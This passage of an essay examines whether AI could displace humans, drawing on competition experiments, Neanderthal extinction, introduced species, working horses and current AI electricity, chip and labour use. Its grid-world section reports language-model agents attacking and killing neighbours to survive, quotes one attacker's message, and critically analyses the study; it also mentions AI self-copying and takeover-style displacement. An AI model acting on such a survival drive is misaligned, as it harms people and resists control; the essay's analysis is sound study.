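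In the basic equations, growth rates don't affect which competitor persists. They do when competitors suffer regular losses, which puts people at a disadvantage. Suppose a war destroyed a tenth of humanity and a tenth of all data centres. At 2 percent growth a year, people would need more than five years to recover their numbers. AI might recover in a few months, and could then cover the empty farms with solar panels. A series of such disasters could displace people even if each one hit both sides equally hard.

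*Aurelia* tolerated the waste of the bacteria that Gause used as food, while *caudatum* suffered from it. In later experiments without those bacteria, *caudatum* multiplied faster than *aurelia*.

### The pair that shared a tube

*Aurelia* coexisted with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, in a stable mixture that Gause describes in *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936). *Aurelia* made better use of the bacteria floating near the top of the tube, and *bursaria* of the yeast that settled at the bottom. After a disturbance, their numbers usually returned to the same balance, except in a range of mixtures where one species suffered too much from the other's waste to recover.

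*Paramecium caudatum* could also live with *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources* attributes this to their different diets, and predicts that one species would probably have died out if both had fed mainly on yeast.

Both *aurelia* and *bursaria* could live anywhere in the tube, but competition pushed each towards the food it used best. This gives some support to Bardi's hope that AI would leave the cloudy and cold parts of the Earth to people. But *bursaria* survived because it was the better competitor at the bottom, not because *aurelia* had little use for the bottom. Cloudy land would protect people in the same way only if they could outcompete AI there, and it is hard to see how they could if AI had any use for the land.

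*Bursaria* also gets food from green algae that live inside its single cell and make sugars from light. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the algae. *Bursaria* could live alongside either of two competitors for the same bacteria when it had its algae, but without them one species excluded the other. A rival can't easily get at food inside another organism's cell, but it could reach human crops, which grow in open fields.

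Gause also grew nine kinds of single-celled animals together. Adding phosphate suppressed *Holosticha*. *Bursaria* took its place and then began to crowd out *Halteria*. A computer virus that struck the most common AI might likewise help other AIs more than people.

### Outside the tube

Competitive exclusion is often less final than it appears in a closed vessel. Gause describes how a Soviet researcher, Duplakov, hung glass plates in a lake near Moscow and observed the species that settled on them. There were 13 species after a day and 43 by the ninth day, and the number then stayed about the same for a month. One of the early settlers was *Vorticella*, which feeds on drifting particles. Threads of algae grew over the plates and blocked the current, which caused *Vorticella* to decline. In autumn the algae died back and *Vorticella* multiplied again.

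Some ecologists doubt that competition has much effect on where species live. *Évolution du principe d'exclusion compétitive* (Lobry, 2025), a history of the competitive exclusion principle, quotes P. J. den Boer's 1986 suggestion that a "coexistence principle" could replace it. Den Boer's evidence was that closely related species share habitats more often than expected by chance. That might only mean that related species prefer the same weather and soil, but it does show that similarity alone does not prevent species from coexisting.

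The lake is less reassuring for humans, because *Vorticella* could return to the plates from the surrounding water. For humanity as a whole, the Earth is more like one of Gause's tubes, since nobody will arrive from elsewhere to replace the people who are lost.

### Park's flour beetles

The American ecologist Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*, together in containers of flour. According to *An axiomatic theory for interaction between species in ecology*, one species always eliminated the other, and temperature and humidity usually determined which. *T. castaneum* won in hot, moist flour and *T. confusum* in cool, dry flour. Under intermediate conditions either species could win, and Park could give only the probability of each outcome.

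Park also found that *castaneum* usually won when both species were healthy, but usually lost when the flour contained *Adelina*, a single-celled parasite that harmed *castaneum* more than its competitor.

Small differences in environment can determine which species survives. Lecture notes from Weber State University describe another pair of species in which raising the temperature from 29.1 to 32.3 °C changed which one died out.

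The strong effect of conditions on the beetle experiments is encouraging for humans, who might choose conditions that favour them while they still can. But unlike the beetles, which had to live at the temperature Park set, a superior rival could change the temperature or cure its own infections.

The results under intermediate conditions are a reason for caution about any single outcome. Two containers that started out alike could end with different survivors, as happened in Lo and Zhao's simulations when only the timing of failures varied. Park could set up more containers to estimate the probability of each outcome, but humanity would get only one run. If humans survived, they couldn't tell from that alone how likely their survival had been.

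### Living on a competitor's waste

A competitor can also create a niche for others. In the 1980s and 1990s, the biologist Julian Adams and colleagues grew *Escherichia coli* bacteria descended from a single cell for hundreds of generations on a steady trickle of glucose. The type that was best at taking up glucose leaked acetate, a waste product that can still serve as food, and another type survived by living largely on the acetate. Otherwise, the best glucose eater should have displaced all the others, because glucose was the only food supplied and the bacteria had no separate places to live.

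People could live on an AI economy's leftovers in a similar way. A data centre's waste heat can warm a greenhouse, and a scrapyard of old machines would be a rich source of metal.

However, the arrangement depends on the stronger side being wasteful. Bacteria leak acetate because of how their metabolism works, and they can't decide to stop. An AI might find a use for its waste heat. People also need fresh water and clean air, which the AI's waste could spoil.

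### Parasites in Tierra

In Gause's and Park's experiments, the competitors' inherited traits changed little or not at all. The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted to see evolution at work, and around 1990 he built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processor time. He started with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Tierra introduced random errors into the copies, and when the memory was full it deleted programs, mostly the oldest. In such systems, programs that get copied more become more common without any explicit measure of success, as Pichler (2009) notes in *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems*.

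Before long a program of only 45 instructions appeared. It had lost the part that did the copying and used its neighbours' copying code instead. It was about half as long as the full-length programs, so it took about half the time to copy. It was a parasite, since it couldn't reproduce without full-length programs nearby. When it became too common, it ran short of hosts. Then hosts evolved that the parasites could not exploit. Later came programs that captured the processor time of any parasite that used their code and spent it on copying themselves.

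Ray wrote none of these strategies, and no program in Tierra could intend anything. Tierra therefore supports Hendrycks's claim that selfish behaviour can spread without selfish motives, at least where nobody chooses which programs to copy. Its programs were feral in that respect, although they couldn't run outside the simulation.

Tierra also roughly illustrates how a weaker party might survive by using a stronger one's equipment, as people would if they tapped an AI's power lines. The parasites' trick worked until the hosts changed through random errors, which took many generations. An AI that noticed the missing electricity could change its defences the same day.

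It is uncertain how far this kind of evolution would go. Pichler reports that, with one exception, such systems had failed to keep producing new adaptations for long. But they relied on random changes to simple programs, whereas modern AI systems can rewrite code with a purpose. In Pichler's simulated world, changing the rules for reproduction affected how many different strategies evolved, while changing the amount of food or the number of obstacles made little difference. If AI is similar, control over copying matters more than the amount of resources available.

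### Language models on a grid

Unlike Tierra's programs, language models can plan. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed them in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather sugar. Energy is scattered over a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to have offspring, and it dies if it runs out. Agents can also send messages, give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions list these options but don't tell the agents to survive or to do anything else.

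When energy was plentiful and fighting was impossible, agents running on GPT-4o mini multiplied exponentially for 200 steps. Most reproduced as soon as they had enough energy, while a sizeable minority first saved far more than they needed. The researchers tested only this model without a population limit, because the growing number of agents made the experiment too expensive.

In longer runs of 1,000 steps, with at most 60 agents, behaviour differed by model. GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to attack more when it shared less. GPT-4.1 mini shared little and kept trying to reproduce, but didn't attack. Its agents mostly settled down on the richest patches once they had enough, whereas GPT-4o's kept exploring.

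The harshest test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or shared, with the ordinary instructions and with one added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game:

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" | Shared | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
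| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One attacker messaged its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Killing the neighbour could gain an agent at most about 20 more steps because no food would ever appear, but the agents had no way of knowing that.

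Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials for each entry. GPT-4o's attacks dropped from five to one, but if the added sentence made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. All eight models also date from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

Masumori and Ikegami think the models absorbed a survival instinct from human writing, and take GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" as a sign that its aggression was not mere play. The restraint could equally mean that the model was following whatever story the instructions suggested. The instructions tell the agent that it can "attack and kill" others, list its parent and descendants, and ask about its feelings. In human fiction, two starving strangers introduced this way often fight. Softer wording for the attack made little difference,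 but the other details suggesting such a story remained.

Another test makes a general survival instinct less likely. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure on the far side of a poisoned strip and warned them that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of the trials, compared with all of them when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had killed its neighbour in half of the starvation trials, so it seems to have acted to survive mainly when it had no other task.

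Even agents that never fought could have starved their neighbours by settling on the best patches and filling the grid with offspring.

Reproducing on the grid takes a single command, but in other tests some AI systems have managed to copy themselves onto real computers.

A closer test of the displacement argument would put strong and weak models on the same grid, give each a job that used energy, and let the population grow until food ran short. If the weak models died out without being attacked, the test would reproduce Gause's result with competitors that can plan and talk. Unlike *Paramecium*, the strong models could also choose to leave some food, or give their neighbours something in return for moving. This behaviour might not last for hundreds of generations, because less generous models could come to outnumber the most generous.

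## What happened to species and working animals that met a superior competitor

Outside the laboratory, humans have usually been the superior competitor. Over about the past 50,000 years, they have spread into almost every habitat on land. Some of the species they met died out, many dwindled, and a few became far more numerous than they ever were in the wild.

### The Neanderthals

The Neanderthals are the closest case, because they were humans too. They made tools, used fire and hunted large animals. They had lived in Europe and western Asia for at least 300,000 years when our own species, *Homo sapiens*, spread into Europe, and they had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. Researchers still disagree about whether *Homo sapiens* outcompeted them and, if so, whether it had to be superior to do so.

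Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, asked whether climate could explain why the Neanderthals disappeared. They combined the locations of dated archaeological sites with simulated Ice Age climates to estimate the conditions in which Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* could each live. They then used the Neanderthals' niche in a cold period to predict where they could have lived in the milder period that followed, about 38,600 to 36,500 years ago. The milder climate should have let Neanderthals live across a larger area, but their known sites from that time are all near the Mediterranean, while those of *Homo sapiens* cover much of central and southern Europe. Banks and colleagues concluded that competition had driven the Neanderthals out.

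The test used only five Neanderthal sites from the milder period. In its strictest version, the projection marked 46 percent of the map as suitable, and three of the five sites fell inside that area. If five sites were placed at random, three or more would fall inside it about 43 percent of the time. (The paper gives 14 percent, which is the chance of four or more.) The dates are also doubtful. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018) cites work that attributes the latest dates from Spain and Portugal to contamination and puts the youngest sites there at 41,000 to 42,000 years old. If so, there may have been no Neanderthals left in the milder period.

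*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) uses the Lotka-Volterra equations but lets a group's carrying capacity depend on its culture, such as the quality of its tools. Larger groups invent more, and better tools feed more people, so a population can settle at either of two sizes. Suppose that a region can feed 1,000 people with simple tools or 3,000 with advanced ones, and that newcomers with advanced tools each compete with Neanderthals half as strongly as other Neanderthals do. Neanderthals who also had advanced tools would survive, but those with simple tools would die out, because they could recover from low numbers only if each newcomer competed less than a third as strongly.

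In this model, a small group with more culture can exclude a larger one with less, even if neither species is more intelligent. This supports the objection, raised against premise 1, that people owe their dominance to culture rather than to individual brains, though AI systems can also share what they learn.

*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) models Neanderthals and modern humans spreading across a landscape. In the model, modern humans can arrive in two waves. The first is sparse and has few skilled toolmakers, and Neanderthals live alongside it. The second has more people and more skill, and may replace them. Unless the two niches overlap almost completely, the species coexist for a long time, and an observer during the first wave might have thought the arrangement stable.

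The case that *Homo sapiens* was superior to Neanderthals rests mainly on *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020), which simulated both species moving around Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. Timmermann could switch climate shifts, interbreeding and competition on or off. The simulated extinction looked realistic only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food. The model doesn't include a reason for this advantage, but Timmermann's institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, suggests hunting methods, resistance to disease or higher fertility.

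Other models produce the Neanderthals' extinction without giving modern humans any advantage. In Kolodny and Feldman (2017), *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands. At each step a random band dies out and a copy of another random band takes its place. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa. If there is room for 100 bands, the descendants of a newly settled band have a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over Europe. Most fail, but after 300 arrivals the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 95 percent. Because no Neanderthals migrate to Africa, they always disappear in the long run.

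Kolodny and Feldman compared this with the archaeological record, assuming that the species overlapped for 12,000 years. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, the model would be inconsistent with the record only if each territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years.

Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, reply that population numbers can't be an explanation by themselves, because they are bound up with competition and the environment. This seems right, since a band that settles an empty valley in Kolodny and Feldman's model keeps other bands out. The two species therefore compete for room, even though neither has an advantage over the other. A population can disappear simply because a rival keeps arriving. If AI-run farms sometimes replaced human farms that had closed, but human farms never replaced AI-run ones, human farms would eventually disappear.

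### What newer studies add

In November 2026 a Spanish team published a simulation of Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* bands that tracked how much food the land could provide. In an earlier version, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal* reports that *Homo sapiens* made Neanderthal extinction more likely even without a selective advantage. Where *Homo sapiens* numbers stayed low, Neanderthals died out in only 2 percent of the simulations, according to Rueda (2026), in *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales*. Extinction was much more common in most of the simulations. Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes one group of 12,982 runs in which Neanderthals died out 98.2 percent of the time. Isolated bands were the most vulnerable because they had no neighbours to help them recover from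 a bad winter.

The Neanderthals may have been in decline before *Homo sapiens* settled in Europe. Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, found that Neanderthal numbers fell during that earlier period even though the territory that suited them held steady or grew. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, argue that small numbers alone might have been enough to drive them extinct. In a small population, relatives mate with each other, people have trouble finding partners (an example of an Allee effect), and a run of bad luck can wipe out the whole group.

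Recent DNA evidence weakens the first part of that explanation, at least for one region. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, found little inbreeding among 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France. One of the researchers told Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, that the population "does not seem to be dying out". But Heidelberg Academy of Sciences' *Late Neanderthals in Europe originated from a single population* describes low genetic diversity across Europe and a drastic fall in numbers between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago.

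A species can also disappear through interbreeding. The anthropologist Chris Stringer suggests in Day's article that Neanderthals were losing fertile members to *Homo sapiens* groups and getting none back. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) models the opposite flow, in which small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities. If one parent in 100 in each generation came from outside, only about 0.03 percent of the original genes would remain after 20,000 years. No Neanderthal communities survive, though people with ancestry from outside Africa still carry 1 or 2 percent Neanderthal DNA.

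Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to competition as the explanation for Neanderthal extinction in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*. They mapped the best habitat for Neanderthals and for *Homo sapiens* and found subtle differences. They think competition may not have been the main cause, although it could have mattered more in western Europe. Ancient Origins' *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction* reports that the overlap between the two habitats never exceeded 5 percent of either. But such maps are based on where people lived. If *Homo sapiens* had already driven Neanderthals out of the valleys that both wanted, the overlap would look small because of competition. In Gause's experiments, two species of *Paramecium* similarly divided up a tube in which either could have lived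 anywhere.

Climate alone now looks like a poor explanation, and most of these studies treat the arrival of *Homo sapiens* as part of the cause. They don't settle whether *Homo sapiens* had to be superior, because very different models can reproduce a single extinction. How worrying the case is for people today depends on the answer. If the Neanderthals died out because there were only a few thousand of them, eight billion people are in a much safer position. But if they died out because the newcomers got more food from the same land, a larger population would only have delayed extinction.

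### Introduced species

People have carried thousands of plants and animals to new places, which gives ecologists many more cases to study. In *Biotic Globalization* (2003), Mark Davis found that introduced predators and diseases had caused many well-documented extinctions, especially on islands and in lakes. On Guam, for example, the brown tree snake wiped out most of the native forest birds by eating them. But Davis found surprisingly few extinctions that could be attributed to competition. About 2,000 foreign plant species now grow wild in New Zealand, roughly as many as it had native ones, and Dov Sax and Steven Gaines count only three native plants lost in *Species invasions and extinction* (2008).

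Researchers have long disagreed about how many extinctions introduced species have helped cause. Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla, in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?* (2004), found that the main international database listed introduced species as a cause in fewer than 2 percent of 762 extinctions. Miguel Clavero and Emili García-Berthou replied in 2005 that the database listed no cause for most species. They found that introduced species had contributed to 54 percent of the 170 animal extinctions whose causes they could trace. A 2023 assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, put the figure at 60 percent of recorded extinctions. These findings don't contradict Davis, because most of the damage researchers have traced came from predators, diseases and changes to habitat.

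Davis offers two explanations. Competition may cause extinctions more slowly than predation does, in which case some are still to come. Or it may be less dangerous, because a competitor seldom takes everything another species needs.

British squirrels show how competition and disease can combine. Grey squirrels, which people brought from North America in the nineteenth century, now outnumber native red squirrels by roughly nine to one. Greys eat much of the same food as reds and carry a virus that kills reds but rarely harms greys. Greys have replaced reds about 20 times as fast where the virus is present as where it is absent. A superior intelligence might likewise harm people more through by-products, such as heat or pollution, than by using up what they need.

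Competition has caused few extinctions, but this is less reassuring because AI doesn't use land the way a foreign plant does. A new grass in a meadow takes some of the water and light, and the native flowers grow in the gaps, whereas a solar farm or data centre that replaces a wheat field takes the whole field. For the wheat, this is habitat loss, which IPBES ranks as the most damaging human pressure on nature on land in the past 50 years. AI's use of electricity is closer to ordinary competition, since people could still buy what was left, though perhaps at a price they couldn't afford.

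### Who survived the spread of humans

Large animals suffered first. *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, 2004) reports that around the end of the Ice Age, Australia lost 88 percent of its genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals over 44 kilograms, South America 83 percent and North America 72 percent, but Africa only 18 percent. Climate change contributed in some places, and much of the human contribution came from hunting rather than competition.

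An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, cites the African figure as a reason for some hope, because large animals there had evolved alongside humans. But those animals had about two million years to adapt to hunters who improved very slowly, while people would have decades at most to adapt to a superior rival.

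The ecologist Chris Johnson found in 2002 that slow breeding predicted extinction better than body size did. Mammals whose females had less than one offspring a year were more likely than not to die out, and human mothers are well below that rate.

The survivors now live in a world that humans dominate by weight. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), estimate the total mass of living mammals:

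| Group | Millions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 |

Humans and livestock make up about 94 percent of the total weight of mammals, slightly less than in the older estimate that Boudry and Friederich use, and 98 percent on land. In the 1850s, wild mammals still weighed about as much as people and their domestic animals combined. Yet fewer than 2 percent of known mammal species have died out since 1500, and most have so far survived as small remnants of their former populations.

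Animals have survived alongside people in at least five ways:

| How they survived | Example | Numbers today | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote refuge | Mountain gorillas | Just over 1,000 | All but about 800 square kilometres of forest |
| Human waste | Brown rats | Very many, but nobody has a good count | Constant trapping and poisoning |
| Usefulness | Chickens | More than 25 billion | Confinement, and for most meat birds death at about six weeks |
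| Affection | Dogs | At least 700 million | Control over breeding, and in flat-faced breeds often the ability to breathe easily |
| Legal protection | Humpback whales of the western South Atlantic | About 25,000 | A fall from about 27,000 to 450 before protection worked |

Chickens are the most numerous of these animals and probably have the worst lives, so the number of survivors is a poor measure of how well they live. Rats kept more freedom than chickens, since nobody decides where rats sleep or which of them mate. People living on the leftovers of an AI economy might keep their freedom too, if the AI found it too much trouble to remove them.

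Waste can also poison the animals that live on it. India's white-rumped vultures lived largely on dead cattle. In the 1990s farmers began to treat their cattle with diclofenac, a cheap painkiller that destroys vultures' kidneys, and by 2007 about 99.9 percent of the birds were gone. The farmers did not mean to harm the vultures and gained nothing from their deaths.

Humpbacks recovered because governments agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, but by then whalers had already killed most of the large whales. Cheaper products had also replaced most uses of whale oil, so whales were no longer worth much and protecting them was affordable. Remoteness alone no longer protects the gorillas, whose refuge also depends on guards and on tourists who pay to see them.

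None of these animals survived by owning property or trading, so their history can't show whether ownership and trade, two of the more promising routes for humans, would work.

### The American horse

Usefulness protects an animal only until something else does its job better. The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses in 1983, and American horses are still the standard example. These are approximate numbers of horses and mules in the United States, on farms only up to 1960:

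| Year | Millions |
|---|---|
| 1915 | 26 |
| 1930 | 19 |
| 1945 | 12 |
| 1960 | 3 |
| 2023 | 7 (horses only, on and off farms) |

Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and the number of American horses kept rising for several years. Then trucks took over hauling in the cities and tractors took over ploughing, and by 1960 the number had fallen by almost 90 percent.

Few working horses remained because they cost too much to feed. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which a horse could have kept its job, but that wage no longer covered its feed. In 1915 American farmers used about a quarter of their harvested cropland to feed horses and mules. A tractor burned fuel only when working, and a farmer who bought one could sell the oats or plant something else. People took back the horses' land without any hostility,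 and the displacement argument expects AI to take people's land in the same way.

Many horses were slaughtered, but farmers could have brought about most of the fall in numbers just by breeding fewer foals. The population shrank by a little under 5 percent a year, and a horse lives for about 25 years. A human population could shrink in the same way if people stopped having children, but people, unlike horses, make that decision for themselves.

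Horse numbers recovered after 1960 because Americans had more money and liked riding. In 2017 only about half a million of the country's 7.2 million horses did traditional work such as herding cattle or pulling ploughs. Most of the others were for leisure, showing and racing. The recovery was mostly in different kinds of horse, the ones that were fun to ride. American owners had registered only 85 new Percherons in 1954, although this heavy French breed had been the country's most popular draft horse. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* adds that the fall in numbers would have been even steeper if people had been able to buy artificial horses that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun.

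Unlike horses, human workers can learn new trades and own property. A ploughman who bought shares in a tractor company could gain from the machine that replaced him. People who own part of the AI economy stand to gain from it, as farmers did from tractors. Those who have only their labour to sell are in a position closer to the horse's, although they can vote to tax the owners.

Workers, unlike horses, can also organise. In 1960 the dockers' union on the American West Coast let employers bring in labour-saving machinery in return for $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The dockers got this deal because they could close the ports, and they made it while employers still needed their labour. Workers whom AI had already replaced could not threaten to strike, though as voters they might still win a share of the gains.

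As long as humans control the courts and the police, the horse is a poor model for a human worker, but the comparison would fit much better under premise 4 of the displacement argument.

### How much the record can prove

Besides *Homo sapiens*, at least four kinds of human were alive 100,000 years ago: Neanderthals, Denisovans and two small-bodied species on islands in Southeast Asia. All four are extinct. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating from few cases, puts the chance of a loss in the next case at (losses + 1) / (cases + 2). If the four extinctions are treated as comparable cases, that chance is 5/6, or 83 percent.

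But this estimate depends mostly on which cases we count. *Homo sapiens* was the newcomer each time, so the four cases may not be independent, and counting them as one lowers the estimate to 67 percent. If we count all four but add the seven living species of great ape, which also met *Homo sapiens* and survived, it falls to 38 percent.

Other human species, which hunted the same game and sheltered in the same caves as our ancestors, disappeared, while forest apes, which live mostly on fruit and leaves, survive in remnant populations. This is what we would expect if niche overlap mattered. But the other humans may also have been fewer to begin with, and logging and hunting might yet wipe out the apes.

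The evidence is also biased in two opposite directions. Dogs and horses are easy to count, but a species that lost out 40,000 years ago may have left no bones that anyone has found. Nobody knew that Denisovans existed until 2010, when researchers read the DNA in a finger bone from a Siberian cave. Undiscovered extinctions make competition look less harmful than it was. Researchers can also make it look more harmful, because they look for a superior competitor after a species has died out and pay less attention to newcomers that did little harm.

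The largest difference is that no earlier loser built its competitor. Neanderthals could not choose the goals of *Homo sapiens*, delay its arrival or cut off its resources. People can still do all three to AI, at least for now. But building the competitor also helps it spread faster. *Homo sapiens* had to spread across Europe on its own, at perhaps 400 metres a year by one estimate that Wakano and colleagues cite. People are connecting AI to their power grids, banks and armies themselves, and competing to do it first.

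## Competition between people and AI systems now in use

People already supply AI systems with electricity, chips and labor that other people could have used. In late 2026, companies bought the power and employed the staff, and an AI system would have stopped running if its owner had stopped paying for its electricity. So far, the competition for these resources is between people, some of whom want them for AI.

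### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their use rose by 17 percent in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3 percent. That would bring data centres to about 485 terawatt-hours. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used about 1.7 percent of the total but accounted for about a twelfth of the year's increase. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that more appliances, air conditioners and heat pumps also pushed up demand.

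Data centres run email, banking and video as well as AI. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025, much faster than use by data centres as a whole, according to BusinessGreen's *Electricity use from AI data centres surged 50 per cent in 2025*. The IEA expects electricity use by all data centres to double by 2030, and in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* it expects use by the AI-focused ones to triple. Even then, data centres would use only about 3 percent of the world's electricity if other demand kept growing at its present rate.

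AI is using more electricity even though the same task now needs less. The IEA describes the improvement in efficiency as faster than any in the history of energy, but more people are using AI, and for tasks that need more power. In the competition equations, each unit of AI burdens people less than it used to, but the number of units has grown faster than that burden has shrunk.

Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, mostly because of data centres, and the IEA expected them to spend 75 percent more in 2026. Their data centres compete with people for electricity, but people use much of what the centres produce, just as a bakery's neighbours get bread from the electricity it uses. A superior rival that used the same electricity for its own purposes would give people nothing in return.

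### What households pay

A Massachusetts Institute of Technology working paper estimates that data centres have raised American household electricity rates by 2.1 percent, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At the July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds about $3.40 a month for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. The effect could grow, since Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres could use 11.8 percent of American electricity by 2030.

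CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026) reports a study in which lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost, a difference that a national average does not show.

Data centres could also make electricity cheaper. Suppose a power company has costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents for each. A new data centre buys another 500 million kilowatt-hours and adds $30 million to the company's costs. The company could now charge everyone 8.7 cents. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, argues that rates should fall in such cases, but that some American power companies are calculating them from new costs and old sales figures, which would give 13 cents in this example.

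If Burgess is right, some of the increase comes from how people set prices, and regulators could reverse that part. But new power stations and lines can be expensive enough to raise even the fair price. If the data centre added $80 million to costs instead of $30 million, the fair price would be 12 cents, and accurate accounting would not bring it back to 10 cents.

### Water, land and memory chips

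Data centres use little water and land compared with farming. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres had used about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, mostly for cooling. That is a few percent of the water used to irrigate American golf courses. The power stations that supplied the data centres used roughly 12 times as much water as the centres did. One of the largest sites, which Meta began building in Louisiana in 2024, started with 2,250 acres of former farmland. The United States has nearly 900 million acres of farmland. A large site can still greatly affect a town that draws water from the same wells.

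Memory chips are different, because AI already takes a large part of the supply. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders account for about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 percent in 2026, and sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

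This is a small version of Korinek's race for resources, in which the demand for machines raises the price of something people also want. People who can only afford a cheap phone lose the most. But people don't need memory chips to survive, and high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, which are easier to add than farmland would be.

These figures support one half of premise 3 of the displacement argument, that AI needs things people use. They can't show whether AI would want those things for itself, because its electricity bill would be the same whether or not it would resist its owner's attempt to cut the power.

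### How much work AI has taken over

AI companies report the most rapid change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the exact figure may be off, but lenient rating would hardly explain such a large change in six months.

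Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October, which Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two figures measure different things, since an AI might lead a research project while people still corrected much of its code. The companies may therefore differ less than their accounts suggest.

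Both figures are relevant to premise 2, that an AI could come to outperform humans at nearly every task. They show fast progress in one kind of work, which suits AI unusually well because researchers do it on computers, they can test many of the results automatically, and their employers built the tools.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk once connected more than 500,000 workers with small paid tasks that computers struggled with, such as tagging images and transcribing recordings. Amazon set its closure for 30 September 2026, and TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* links the decision to AI's effect on this kind of work. The workers depended on gaps in what computers could do, and many of those gaps have closed. People who hope to live on work that AI can't yet do could face the same problem.

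### Employment and the labour share

Studies of whole economies have found much smaller effects, and some have found none:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs did not suffer a similar fall.
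- Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average changes of more than 2 percent.
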